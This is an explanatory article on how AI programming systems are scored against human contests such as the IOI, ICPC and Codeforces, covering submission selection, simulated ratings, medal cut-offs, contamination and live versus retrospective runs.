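| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program represents each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, program with longest reasoning represents each cluster | 446.75 |

Only the last of these scores is above the year's gold cut-off of 438.3. Each comes from one run, so small differences mean little, but the tournament scored more than 90 points higher than the simpler methods.

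Starting with submissions from the largest cluster worked for AlphaCode but was no better than random selection here. Like majority voting, this method fails when correct programs are rare, as they often are on hard IOI subtasks.

Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning did slightly worse than chance, although OpenAI had used a similar rule for o3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes another system that sampled 500 programs per problem and removed those that failed the example tests, exceeded a length limit or came with a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. It then submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. How well the rule works may depend on these filters and on the model. In GenCluster, using reasoning length to choose which program represented each cluster in the tournament added 40 points.

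Running more tests made the clusters purer but also more numerous, so finding the right one became harder. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the top 50 clusters. That isn't always enough, because all the subtasks of a problem share the same 50 submissions.

Samadi and colleagues also varied the number of programs generated, while allowing at most 50 submissions per problem. GenCluster scored 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000. The score from submitting every program rose by more, so GenCluster missed more of the points available from the larger set. Generating 5,000 programs per subtask took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took about the same number.

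### Learning from verdicts

In all these systems, the model writes its programs before it sees any verdicts. If it instead receives the verdict on one program before writing the next, the attempts are no longer independent. The chance of solving a problem within k attempts becomes

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$$

where p_j is the chance that attempt j succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The pass@k formula is the special case where every p_j is the same.

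Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. At least one of two independent attempts would then succeed 19% of the time. If feedback from a failed first attempt raises the second attempt's chance to 30%, the overall chance becomes 37%. Feedback can also lower the overall chance, to about 12% if the model uses its second attempt to patch a bad approach and has only a 2% chance of success.

The standard pass@k estimator doesn't work for such a system either, so an evaluator has to repeat the whole process and average the final scores. Each run counts as one observation, even if it generates 1,000 programs.

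Ficek and colleagues evaluated their five-round system, GenCorrect, in this way. In each round, it submits ten programs selected for having dissimilar code. The next prompt includes the best score so far on every subtask and four earlier programs. One is the best submission from the latest round, and the other three are chosen for their overall strength or their progress on unfinished subtasks. The model is told to pick one unfinished subtask and use the earlier programs only as inspiration.

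This suits the IOI's scoring well, because a new program can fail everything the system has already solved and still add points.

Ficek and colleagues tested two models on the 2025 IOI, Nano-CC with 30 billion parameters and Ultra-CC with 550 billion. The GenCorrect scores are averages over five runs:

| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One program per problem (Score@1) | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect after round one, 10 submissions | 360.6 | 343.9 |
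| GenCorrect after round five, 50 submissions | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| All of 200 independent samples (Score@200) | 461 | 505 |
| Rounds needed to pass the gold cut-off | 4 | 3 |

In round one, the system submitted ten of its 200 programs and scored 100 to 161 points less than the models' Score@200. After five rounds, its 50 submissions scored about as much as 200 submissions without feedback. Ultra-CC scored lower than Nano-CC in round one but finished 34 points ahead.

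Feedback may not explain all of the improvement between rounds one and five, because the system also generated 800 more programs per problem and made 40 more submissions. To isolate the effect of feedback, one could generate 1,000 programs at once, choose 50 to submit without seeing any verdicts, and compare the score with the one from round five.

On the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC finals, more rounds helped less. Nano-CC went from solving 8.6 problems to 9.4. Ultra-CC went from 9.0 to 9.6 by the second round and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that an accept-or-reject verdict gives the model less information than subtask scores do. This is plausible, but the few remaining problems may also have been too hard for the models, whatever feedback they received.

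### Nemotron-Cascade and the count of submissions

Two models from Nvidia used feedback after every submission instead of after every ten. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a system that generates 20 programs per subtask in each round, discards those that fail the example tests and submits the most promising one. The next prompt includes up to five recent failed programs with their verdicts, and the accepted solutions to other subtasks of the same problem. The limit of five is meant to keep early failures from having too much influence on later attempts. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the system scored 343.37 on the 2025 IOI, enough for a silver medal.

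*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) reports a score of 439.28 for a newer model with 40 programs per round. This was less than one point above the gold cut-off, so the exact number of submissions matters a great deal.

*Nemotron-Cascade* allows up to 50 rounds per problem, which matches the IOI limit if each round uses one submission. Yang and colleagues say they follow the official rules, but they allow up to 50 rounds per *subtask*, so a problem with six subtasks could use up to 300 submissions. They may have applied a separate limit per problem, but they don't make this clear.

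They also report a score of 507.66 "within 5000 generations". At 40 programs per round, that is 125 rounds, far more than the 50 they allow. Unless they used larger rounds, they must have made more submissions than a contestant gets. The score is useful evidence of what the model can do with more attempts, but it shouldn't be compared with scores earned under the 50-submission limit.

### One program and no verdicts

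Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) benchmark has a much smaller submission budget. Each model works inside a coding agent, where it can write and compile programs, run the example tests and write its own. It has no internet access and can't see the official tests. When it finishes, the judge scores the one program left in its workspace. The model gets no score feedback and can't combine its best subtask scores from several submissions.

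The benchmark covers 18 problems from three years of the IOI, and a model's result is its average percentage of the available points. These were the leaders on 19 November 2026:

| Model | Score | Tokens per test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100.00% | 8.22 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.00% | 0.96 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | 0.97 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% | 4.70 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | 4.50 million |

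A score of 100% means that the final program for every problem earned full marks without any help from the judge. A larger submission budget couldn't improve these two models' scores, although it might raise lower-ranked models' scores considerably. The limit doesn't account for how much work the models did before submitting. Gemini 4 Argon used more than eight times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra to reach the same score.

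An earlier version of the benchmark gave the agent a grading tool to use while it worked. Vals AI keeps those results on a separate leaderboard and says they aren't comparable with the new ones. The difference is in the *harness*, the software around the model that prompts it, runs its code and controls what feedback it receives. If a model scored 60% with the grading tool and 50% without it, its programming ability would be the same in both cases.

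Smaller rules in the harness also affect scores. Claude Sonnet 5 used up its output limit of 128,000 tokens on 13 of the 18 problems before writing any code. The harness let it continue each time, but a stricter one would have given it zero for those problems.

### What a report should state

Most of the systems tested on the IOI worked within a limit of 50 submissions per problem, but they generated very different numbers of programs. These are the maximum totals for a whole contest of six problems, calculated from the published settings:

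| System | Programs generated | Use of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GenCorrect | 6,000 | Writing new programs |
| o3 | 6,144 | None described |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (439.28 points) | 12,000 if the count is per problem, 78,000 if per subtask | Writing new programs |
| o1-ioi | 60,000 if the count is per problem, more if per subtask | Skipping solved subtasks and filtering candidates |
| GenCluster | 195,000 | Skipping solved subtasks |

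A report should therefore say how many programs the system generated and whether that number is per problem, per subtask or per round. If it gives a submission limit, such as "up to 50 submissions", it should also say which of these the limit applies to and how many submissions the system made.

The report also needs to include what each verdict contained and how the system used it. GenCorrect with Nano-CC scored higher than GenCluster while generating about 3% as many programs, but feedback may not account for the whole difference, because Nano-CC was also the stronger model. Ficek and colleagues measured its Score@1 as 291, compared with about 244 for gpt-oss-120b, the model that GenCluster used.

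The effect of selection is much easier to judge when researchers also report the average score from the same number of random submissions and the score from submitting every program. OpenAI gave figures of both kinds for o1-ioi. If the system learns from verdicts, it is also useful to report its score with the same numbers of programs and submissions but no feedback. Researchers should also state whether the main score is an average or comes from a single run.

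The ICPC does not cap submissions, so the number of rejected programs is essential for interpreting a result. Yang and colleagues generated up to 1,000 programs per problem for the 2025 finals and solved ten of the 12 problems, but two of these took more than 100 submissions each. At 20 minutes per rejection, each of the two would have added at least 2,000 minutes of penalty time, more than the winning team's total for the whole contest. The system would have lost a tie with any human team that also solved ten.

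## Contest scores, ratings and medal conversions

Evaluators take several steps to get from a judge's verdicts to a claim that a system performed at "gold medal level". They first combine the attempts at each problem. For the IOI, they keep the best result on each subtask, and for the ICPC, they count a problem as solved once one program passes. They then add up the results across problems and compare the total with human contestants' results to get a place, a medal or, on Codeforces, a rating.

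### From a place to a rating

Codeforces uses a version of the Elo system, which was originally designed for chess. If contestants A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

$$P(A\text{ ahead of }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead of the other. A 200-point rating difference raises the higher-rated contestant's chance to 76%, and a 400-point difference raises it to 91%.

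A system that has only attempted past problems has no official rating, so researchers simulate one. They work out the score its programs would have earned in a past contest, insert it into the final standings and look for the rating that best fits its place. If the system comes in place m, then m − 1 people finished ahead of it. Its rating r should therefore satisfy

$$m-1=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(r-r_i)/400}}$$

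where r_1 to r_n are the ratings of the n human contestants. The right-hand side is the number of people we would expect to finish ahead of a contestant rated r. It falls as r rises, so a computer can find r by trying values and narrowing the range.

Suppose 50 contestants are rated 1,400, another 50 are rated 1,800, and the system comes 20th, with 19 people ahead of it. If the system were rated 1,800, the formula would predict 29.5 people ahead of it, so that rating is too low. A rating of 2,000 is too high, because the formula would predict only 13.5. At 1,920 it predicts 19.1, so the simulated rating is about 1,920.

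The equation has no finite solution for the winner, because nobody finished ahead of them and no finite rating makes the expected number of participants ahead zero. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts m instead of m − 1 on the left of the equation. This makes little difference in the middle of the standings, but it gives the winner a finite rating, about 2,490 in this example. A winner's simulated rating therefore depends heavily on the formula and on who else took part.

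### OpenAI's simulated ratings

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI simulated 12 Codeforces contests held between December 2023 and August 2024. All were open to Division 1, the division for the strongest contestants. The model had ten submissions for each problem, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any submission passed the full tests.

Codeforces also rewards speed, and a model can work on every problem at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. The company estimated that o3's rating would have been higher if its score had reflected its real speed with enough hardware.

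The submission rule was slightly more generous than the one for people. During a contest, people see only preliminary test results, so a program that passes these tests can still fail later. OpenAI expected this difference to have little effect, because the preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually strong and o3 seldom failed many times before succeeding.

OpenAI then chose the rating that made the model's places in all the contests most likely, given the ratings of the human contestants. It weighted the results to stop the largest contests from dominating. With a single contest, this method gives the same answer as the equation above. OpenAI also checked that the method recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

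| System | Simulated rating | Percentile given by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The three o1-ioi rows use the same model. Filtering and selection added 407 points to its rating, while the extra training that turned o1 into o1-ioi added 134. According to the Elo formula, o1-ioi with full selection would finish ahead of o1-ioi without filtering or selection in 91% of contests. A simulated rating therefore describes the whole system, including how it chooses submissions.

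### From a rating to a percentile

Percentiles are easier to understand than ratings, but they depend on which people are in the comparison. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark that also reports ratings comparable with those of people, includes a table of percentiles based on public Codeforces ratings from November 2024. Yang and colleagues also give percentiles for the models they tested. Here are the percentiles for OpenAI's ratings, with the nearest match from one of the other sources:

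| Rating | OpenAI | Other source |
|---|---|---|
| 808 | 11th | 31st (CodeElo) |
| 1258 | 62nd | 63rd (CodeElo) |
| 1673 | 89th | 92nd (CodeElo) |
| 2214 | 98th | 99.4th (Yang and colleagues, for 2212) |

The two comparisons differ most on GPT-4o's rating of 808, which is higher than 11% of people's ratings in one and 31% in the other. They also differ substantially at the top, where the 98th percentile leaves 2% of people ahead and the 99.4th leaves only 0.6%.

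The most likely explanation is that the sources counted different people. OpenAI used the leaderboard of active participants, whereas *CodeElo* describes its group as all human participants. People who entered a few contests and gave up may be in only one group. A percentile is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says who is in the group and when the ratings were collected.

### How far a simulated rating can move

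The first report on DeepSeek-R1 gave it a Codeforces rating of 2,029, but a later report gave the same version 1,530. A contestant with the higher rating would be expected to finish ahead of one with the lower rating 95% of the time. Zheng and colleagues cite this case as a reason to test how much the details of a simulation affect the rating. They ran five models on eight contests from 2025, two from each of Codeforces's four divisions.

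The first experiment varied the order of submissions. A failed attempt lowers the score only if it comes before a successful one, so a model scores best if its correct program goes first and worst if all its failures go first. On one contest, changing the order shifted Qwen3-235B's rating by 394 points. The effect was usually much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it averaged 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 points with nine.

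The choice of contests mattered more. DeepSeek v3.1 had an average rating of 2,070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, which has the easiest problems. In an easy contest, many people solve nearly everything, so one missed problem or a few failed attempts can drop a contestant many places.

Repeating the whole experiment also changed the ratings. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 over the eight contests in its first run, then 1,503 and 1,483 in the next two. Kimi K2 was much steadier, with all three averages between 1,919 and 1,948. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved a single problem in one run and none in another, and its rating for that contest changed by 1,348 points.

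These experiments are stronger evidence that the effects exist than of how large they usually are. They cover only eight contests, a language model rather than the contest organisers wrote the tests, and the largest differences are the most extreme results from many comparisons. Averaging over more contests would reduce random variation, but it wouldn't remove the effect of choosing one division over another.

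The results for Nemotron-Cascade 2 show how large that effect can be. Yang and colleagues simulated 40 contests and reported a rating of 2,320, which is the plain average of 40 separate ratings ranging from 1,882 to 3,830. Their results for each contest make it possible to split the average:

| Contests | Number | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Division 1, or both divisions together | 11 | 2,761 |
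| Division 2 only | 29 | 2,152 |
| All | 40 | 2,320 |

The model came first in ten of the Division 2 contests, but none of these wins gave it a rating above 2,260. In the Division 2 part of Round 1012, it finished ahead of more than 8,500 people and got a rating of 2,007, while in the Division 1 part it came 24th out of 653 and got 3,057. Winning shows that a system is stronger than its opponents, but not how much stronger if they all have fairly low ratings.

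The same results could have produced a rating several hundred points higher or lower with a different mix of contests. This 2,320 is therefore not directly comparable with o3's 2,724, which came only from contests open to Division 1. Yang and colleagues also seem to deduct nothing for time, since they credit their model with full points, such as 500 out of 500, on problems it solves without a failed attempt, while OpenAI gave o3 the score of a median human solver.

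### Ratings from problem difficulty

A rating can also be estimated without the contest standings. After a contest, Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating d, chosen so that a contestant rated d would have had a 50% chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) uses these difficulties to estimate a model's rating from the problems it solves.

Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, write out the calculation. A model with rating R solves problem i with probability

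$$\pi_i(R)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(d_i-R)/400}}$$

The estimate is the value of R that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{solved}}\ln\pi_i(R)+\sum_{\text{unsolved}}\ln\bigl(1-\pi_i(R)\bigr)-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)^2$$

where the first sum covers the problems the model solved and the second covers the ones it didn't. The last term is a *prior*, an initial assumption that ratings near μ_0 are more plausible than distant ones. Without it, a model that solved every problem would have an infinite rating.

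The prior strongly affects the estimated rating of such a model. For example, if a model solves ten out of ten problems rated 2,000 and the prior is centred on 1,500, its estimated rating is about 2,460 when the prior's standard deviation σ_0 is 500, and about 2,670 when σ_0 is 1,000.

This method needs no assumptions about speed or the strength of a particular field. *LiveCodeBench Pro* also lists as an advantage that solving harder problems earns a higher rating than solving the same share of easier ones. That is true if two models attempt different sets of problems, but not if they attempt the same set. Under this formula,

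$$\ln\pi_i(R)-\ln(1-\pi_i(R))=\frac{\ln 10}{400}(R-d_i)$$

so each solved problem adds the same multiple of R to the total, whatever its difficulty. The difficulty d_i adds only a constant, which doesn't affect where the maximum is. A model that solves the five easiest problems in a set of ten therefore gets the same rating as one that solves the five hardest.

The formula also assumes that problems hard for people are hard for models, which isn't always true. With a rating of 2,724, o3 should have a 98% chance of solving a problem rated 2,000 and a 27% chance of solving one rated 2,900. In OpenAI's tests, it solved one problem rated 2,000 in 1 of 1,162 samples and one rated 2,900 in 690 of 1,162.

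### Medal conversions and changing cut-offs

A *medal conversion* compares a system's score on a contest's problems with that contest's medal cut-offs. If the IOI gold cut-off is 360 and the system scores 400, the score is at gold level. Because the cut-offs change from year to year, a score of 400 was enough for gold in 2024 and 2026 but 38.3 points short in 2025.

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a benchmark built from IOI and ICPC problems, lists the medal cut-offs for 11 IOI contests between 2011 and 2024. The gold cut-off ranged from 334 points in 2023 to 480 in 2013 and 2020. Across those contests and the ones in 2025 and 2026, a score of 400 would have won gold five times and silver eight times. At the ICPC World Finals, the lowest gold medallist solved between 6 problems (in 2014) and 11 (in 2020).

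A system could therefore go from gold one year to silver the next without getting worse. A new version can also gain a medal without being better, because the contestants had a bad year. Testing versions on the same problems and reporting points as well as medals gives a better comparison.

### Average scores and the chance of a medal

A system's average score can be at or above the cut-off even if the system often misses the medal. Suppose a contest has 12 problems, and a system always solves eight of them and has a 25% chance of solving each of the other four. On average, it solves 8 + 4 × 0.25 = 9 problems. If nine are needed for gold, the average is exactly at the cut-off, but the system misses gold whenever it fails all four of the uncertain problems. The probability of that is

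$$0.75^4\approx 0.32$$

so it misses gold in 32% of contests.

The result also depends on how an evaluator combines repeated runs. With five runs, one could report the average, take the best run, or count a problem as solved if any run solved it:

| Way of combining the runs | Average number solved | Chance of at least 9 | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 9.0 | 68% | 26% |
| Best of five runs | 10.0 | 99.7% | 78% |
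| Solved in any of five runs | 11.1 | 99.7% | 96% |

The figure in the last row is higher than the one above it because it combines successes from different runs. One run might have solved the ninth and tenth problems and another the eleventh, although no single run solved all three.

Combining attempts in this way can be legitimate. The ICPC allows repeated submissions, so a system could submit its five programs for each problem one after another during the contest, with a penalty for failures that averages 88 minutes in this example. Five attempts are also well within the IOI's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The evaluator should say that the medal came from five attempts.

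Real systems also vary from run to run. After the 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues ran their standard system five times on the problems and got scores from 495.0 to 545.8, averaging 521.72. Every run was far above the gold cut-off, so the gold-level result was stable. The top human score was 498.27, below the system's average but above its lowest run.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 cleared the 2025 gold cut-off by less than a point. If its scores vary by anything like 50 points, another run might well miss gold.

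### Humanity's Last Code Exam

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* contains 235 problems, 146 from the ICPC World Finals and 89 from the IOI. It tests 12 models with five responses per problem, then compares the three strongest with past medallists. It uses the highest of the five scores for each IOI problem and counts an ICPC problem as solved if any response solves it.

On the IOI problems, OpenAI's o4-mini had a pass@1 of 6.48%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5.39%. Yet in the medal comparison, Gemini's scores were high enough for five bronze medals and one silver. It reached silver on the 2021 problems with 292 points, just above that year's cut-off of 289.

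The benchmark's creators say this gap arises because the models know enough to solve the problems but can't do so reliably in a single attempt. If this were the main reason, the models' pass@5 should be much higher than their pass@1, because pass@5 also allows five attempts. It was higher, but only 14.77% for o4-mini and 11.24% for Gemini.

Partial credit explains more of the gap, at least for Gemini. Pass@1 and pass@5 count only programs that score 100 out of 100, whereas the medal totals include points for individual subtasks. Going by its pass@5, Gemini fully solved 10 of the 89 IOI problems. Even if all ten came from the 11 contests in the medal comparison, they would account for only 1,000 points. Gemini's scores in those contests add up to more than 2,000, so over half its points came from problems it never fully solved.

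A pass@1 near 6% is compatible with a bronze medal. About half the contestants at the IOI win a medal, many with partial solutions. In 2023, a contestant needed 153 of the 600 points for bronze.

The scores also varied widely between years. In the medal table, o4-mini has 323 points for the 2013 IOI, enough for bronze, and 0 for 2011. Across 13 years of ICPC finals, it reached gold level only in 2012, when it solved eight problems and the lowest gold medallist solved seven. Reporting only that year would give a misleading picture of the model.

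The benchmark includes only five problems from the 2018 ICPC finals, because the official tests for the others were missing or unusable. Bronze required seven solved problems that year, so even a system that solved all five could not have earned a medal in this comparison. An evaluator has to check that the benchmark contains the whole contest before converting a score into a medal.

### ICPC medals without penalty time

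An ICPC medal conversion usually starts from the number of problems solved. If the system solved more problems than the lowest gold medallist, that number is enough to establish gold, because at most three teams can have solved as many as the system, so it would finish in the top four whatever its penalty time. If it solved the same number as the lowest gold medallist, the medal depends on penalty time.

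Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved ten of the 12 problems from the 2025 finals, and Yang and colleagues claim fourth place and a gold medal. The standings support this conversion. CPHOF, a website that records programming contest results, lists only three teams that solved at least ten problems, so a system with ten would have come fourth even if it lost the ties with Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong, which also solved ten.

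Nemotron-Cascade 2 would have lost both tiebreaks because of the penalties for its rejected submissions. According to the ICPC scoreboard, Tokyo solved ten problems with just 11 submissions.

Nemotron-Cascade 2's gold-level result depended on the last two problems it solved, each of which took more than 100 submissions. With a limit of 100 submissions per problem, it would have solved only eight problems, finished behind the 17 teams that solved nine or more, and won no medal.

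For systems that solved nine problems, the conversion is much less certain. Ficek and colleagues mark nine as the gold threshold for 2025 because Tsinghua won gold in fourth place with nine. But the other 13 teams that solved nine missed gold. One of them, Arizona State University, reported receiving a "Highest Honors" award instead of a medal.

A system with nine solved problems would have needed a total time below Tsinghua's 865 minutes to take fourth place. If it solved them an average of 60 minutes into the contest, those times would add up to 540 minutes. The remaining 325 minutes would allow for at most 16 rejected submissions across the nine problems.

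The two models that Ficek and colleagues tested averaged 9.4 and 9.6 solved problems over five runs each. If every run solved either nine or ten, the first model solved ten in two runs and the second in three. Those runs would have won gold regardless of penalties. The others would have won gold only with a low enough total time, which can't be inferred from the number of problems solved.

Ignoring penalty time matters less when estimating a rough position. Hadhoud and colleagues add each model to past ICPC-style scoreboards as an extra team, using only the number of problems solved. They convert its place to a "virtual rank percentile", from 1 for the top team to 0 for the last. On the 2025 finals scoreboard, a system that solved nine problems could place anywhere from 4th to 18th among 140 teams, depending on its penalty time. Its percentile would be high either way, between 0.88 and 0.98,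 but its result could range from a gold medal to no medal.

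## Offline medal conversions compared with live contests

A system that scores above the gold cut-off would not necessarily have won gold, though readers often take a company's announcement of "gold medal level" to mean that it would. That conclusion also requires that the system had not seen the problems or their solutions before, was scored by the contestants' judge or an equivalent one, and kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions. The developers must also publish the score of a run they committed to in advance, not the best of several. Some people would add that the system's computing resources should be comparable with a contestant's.

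The kind of run determines how many of these conditions hold. In a *retrospective run*, a system attempts the problems after they and the results are public. In a *live run*, it attempts them during the contest, before the problems are public, under a stated set of the contest's rules. Some contests have an official AI track, where the organisers provide the problems and judge the programs. Other live runs are unsupervised, so outsiders must rely on the developers' account of how the run was conducted.

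| Condition | Retrospective run | Unsupervised live run | Official AI track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen problems | Only if training ended before the contest | Yes, if the run took place when reported | Yes |
| Same judge | Yes, if the developers can use the official tests | Yes, if the system uses the contest's platform | Yes |
| Same time and submissions | Possible, but developers often relax the limits | Developers' word | Organisers can enforce the limits |
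| One run, fixed in advance | Hard to check | Developers' word | Partly, because organisers see every submission |
| Comparable resources | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Only if the rules limit hardware |

The main advantages of a live contest are that nobody can have trained the system on the solutions and that the system has to work within the contest's actual time limit. Running live doesn't in itself make the comparison with human contestants fairer, because their scores are the same whether the system attempts the problems that day or a month later.

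### Contamination

*Contamination* means that test problems or their solutions are in a model's training data. Contest problems are especially exposed to it. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAIR* that contestants' solutions become public after a contest. Any model trained later may have been trained on them. It might then reproduce a whole program or reuse only the main idea, which is often the hardest part of an IOI task.

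Even slight memorization of a solution can matter when a system has many attempts. Suppose a model would solve a task once in 10,000 attempts, and training on a solution raises that to once in 20. Pass@1 on that task rises by only about 5 percentage points, but the chance of solving it within 50 independent submissions rises from 0.5% to 92%. If the task is worth 100 points, that could take a system from 300 points to 400, past the 2026 gold cut-off.

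A common check compares a model's results on problems released before and after its training data ends. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 did significantly worse on Codeforces problems released after 2022. This could be because GPT-4 had memorised solutions to earlier problems or because the later problems were harder.

Vals AI tests models on three years of the IOI for the same reason. It says the 2026 problems came out after the models had been trained, and that many models scored lowest on that set. The 2026 problems were also harder for people, with a gold cut-off 77 points lower than in 2025, so a model's lower score that year is weak evidence that it had memorised the earlier problems. The two models with perfect scores also got full marks on the 2026 problems, and if the training dates are right, those 2026 results can't come from memorised solutions.

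Developers can also remove known test problems from the training data. Ficek and colleagues excluded all the problems from the 2025 IOI and ICPC finals and checked the rest of their data for duplicates. However, they were further training an existing model, and this filter couldn't remove anything the model had already learned.

A retrospective run has a second possible leak, because a system with internet access could look up the answer. Vals AI's harness has no internet access for this reason. In a live run, no solution has been published yet, so the internet ban mainly prevents outside help.

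### Tuning on past contests

A system's score on an old contest can be inflated even if no model has read the solutions, because the team may have used scores on that contest to choose the system. Suppose a team tries ten versions of its system on the 2025 IOI problems and keeps the one that scores highest. If every version has a true average of 450 points and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 20, the best of the ten will score about 481 on average. The extra 31 points are luck and would disappear on new problems.

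Human contestants also practise on past problems, so it is fine to prepare a system this way. But it is a mistake to report the system's score on a contest used for practice as if that contest were a fresh test.

To prepare for the 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia used the 2025 problems to compare two "teacher" models, whose worked solutions served as training data. With one program per problem, their model scored 59.4% of the available points when trained on GLM-5.2's solutions and 50.7% when trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. They chose GLM-5.2, made their other design choices the same way, and then ran the system on the 2026 problems. These choices could have slightly inflated the 2025 scores, but not the 2026 score.

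### The same judge

This condition is fairly easy to meet in programming, because the judge is software and organisers often release the tests. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), for example, reports a score of 600 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI, based on submissions that Codeforces ran against hidden tests.

Converting an offline score into a medal is much harder in mathematics, where somebody has to read the proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an Nvidia system that took part officially in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two, for a total of 30, one point above the gold cut-off. Nvidia's own AI graders had also credited the two failed proofs, so a score based on their grading would have been too high. A wrong program can also pass a judge's tests, but at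 the IOI the same tests apply to the contestants.

### The same time and submissions

Retrospective runs can be much stricter than the contest or more generous, as when o1-ioi was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, which took it past the 2024 gold cut-off.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with human contestants on past IOI tasks. The model wrote each program in a single attempt, at medium reasoning effort. On the Prisoner Challenge task, it scored 28.60 points more than the average contestant and 10.24 fewer than the average gold medallist. On every other task, it scored below the average contestant. The contestants had hours to revise and resubmit their programs, so these results probably understate how the model would have done under contest rules. The paper presents the comparison as background rather than as a head-to-head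 test.

Pan and colleagues criticise both of the usual pass rates for omitting part of a live contest. Pass@1 leaves out the feedback that contestants use to correct their programs, and pass@k leaves out the penalties that discourage them from guessing. The objection to pass@k applies to the ICPC and Codeforces but not to the IOI, which has no such penalties.

A real time limit also changes how developers build a system. The version of Nvidia's model that scored 59.4% was too slow to generate the thousands of programs that the contest plan required within five hours. Ficek and colleagues sped it up by storing the model's numbers at lower precision and making other changes. The faster version generated 3.7 times as many tokens per second on each processor, but its score with one program per problem fell to 52.8%. They used it in the contest because it could produce far more candidate programs.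 In a retrospective run with no time limit, they would have had no reason to accept the lower score.

### One run, fixed in advance

A company that makes several runs and announces only the best can truthfully claim a gold that its system would usually miss. If each run has a 30% chance of reaching the gold cut-off, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one gold. The same thing happens if a company enters several contests and announces only the successes.

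A poor result is less likely to go unnoticed when an official track lists its entrants before the contest. IOAI (2026), the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, ran an AI track with written rules alongside its human contest in August 2026. Organisations had to register by 15 July. They received the tasks at the start of each human round, had to keep them private until the official release, and had a six-hour submission window on each of two days.

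Public contest results also include losses by AI models. In the heuristic division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten-hour contest before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Contestants in that division try to get the best possible score on an open-ended task instead of passing a fixed set of tests.

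Even contest organisers may not know how a company ran its system. Pan and colleagues describe how officials at onsite contests search contestants and keep them on an isolated network. Officials can't watch a data centre in the same way, so outsiders usually have to take the company's word that nobody restarted a failed run or gave the system a hint.

### Live results in 2025

OpenAI entered the online AI track of the 2025 IOI under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system finished behind only five of the 330 human participants and ahead of every other AI entrant. About 27 people would normally win gold in a field of that size, so sixth place was well within the gold range.

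The system combined several general-purpose reasoning models. OpenAI had used the best of them at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and did not change it for the IOI. The system used another model and a simple rule to choose which programs to submit.

Pan and colleagues instead describe this result as a "simulated" sixth place for GPT-5-high, and contrast it with that model's 5.9% success rate on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. If The Decoder's account is right, the run was live and used a different set of models, so the low benchmark score is weak evidence about the system that competed.

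Both OpenAI and Google attempted the 2025 ICPC World Finals problems live, in September. These are their results next to those of the two best human teams, whose figures come from ICPC's final scoreboard:

| Entrant | Problems solved | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | Not needed for the ranking |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1478 |
| Google | 10 | 677 |
| The University of Tokyo | 10 | 1116 |

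OpenAI took part in an onsite AI track. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition* (2025), the company said it received the same PDF as the teams, had the same five hours and submitted to the official local judge. It solved 11 problems on the first attempt and the last one on the ninth. The eight rejected submissions would have added 160 minutes of penalty time, but OpenAI would have come first regardless of its time because no team solved all 12 problems.

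According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), GPT-5 wrote correct programs for the first 11 problems. An experimental model chose which programs to submit and solved the last problem itself. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the company hadn't trained any of its models specifically for the ICPC (quoted in Willison, 2025).

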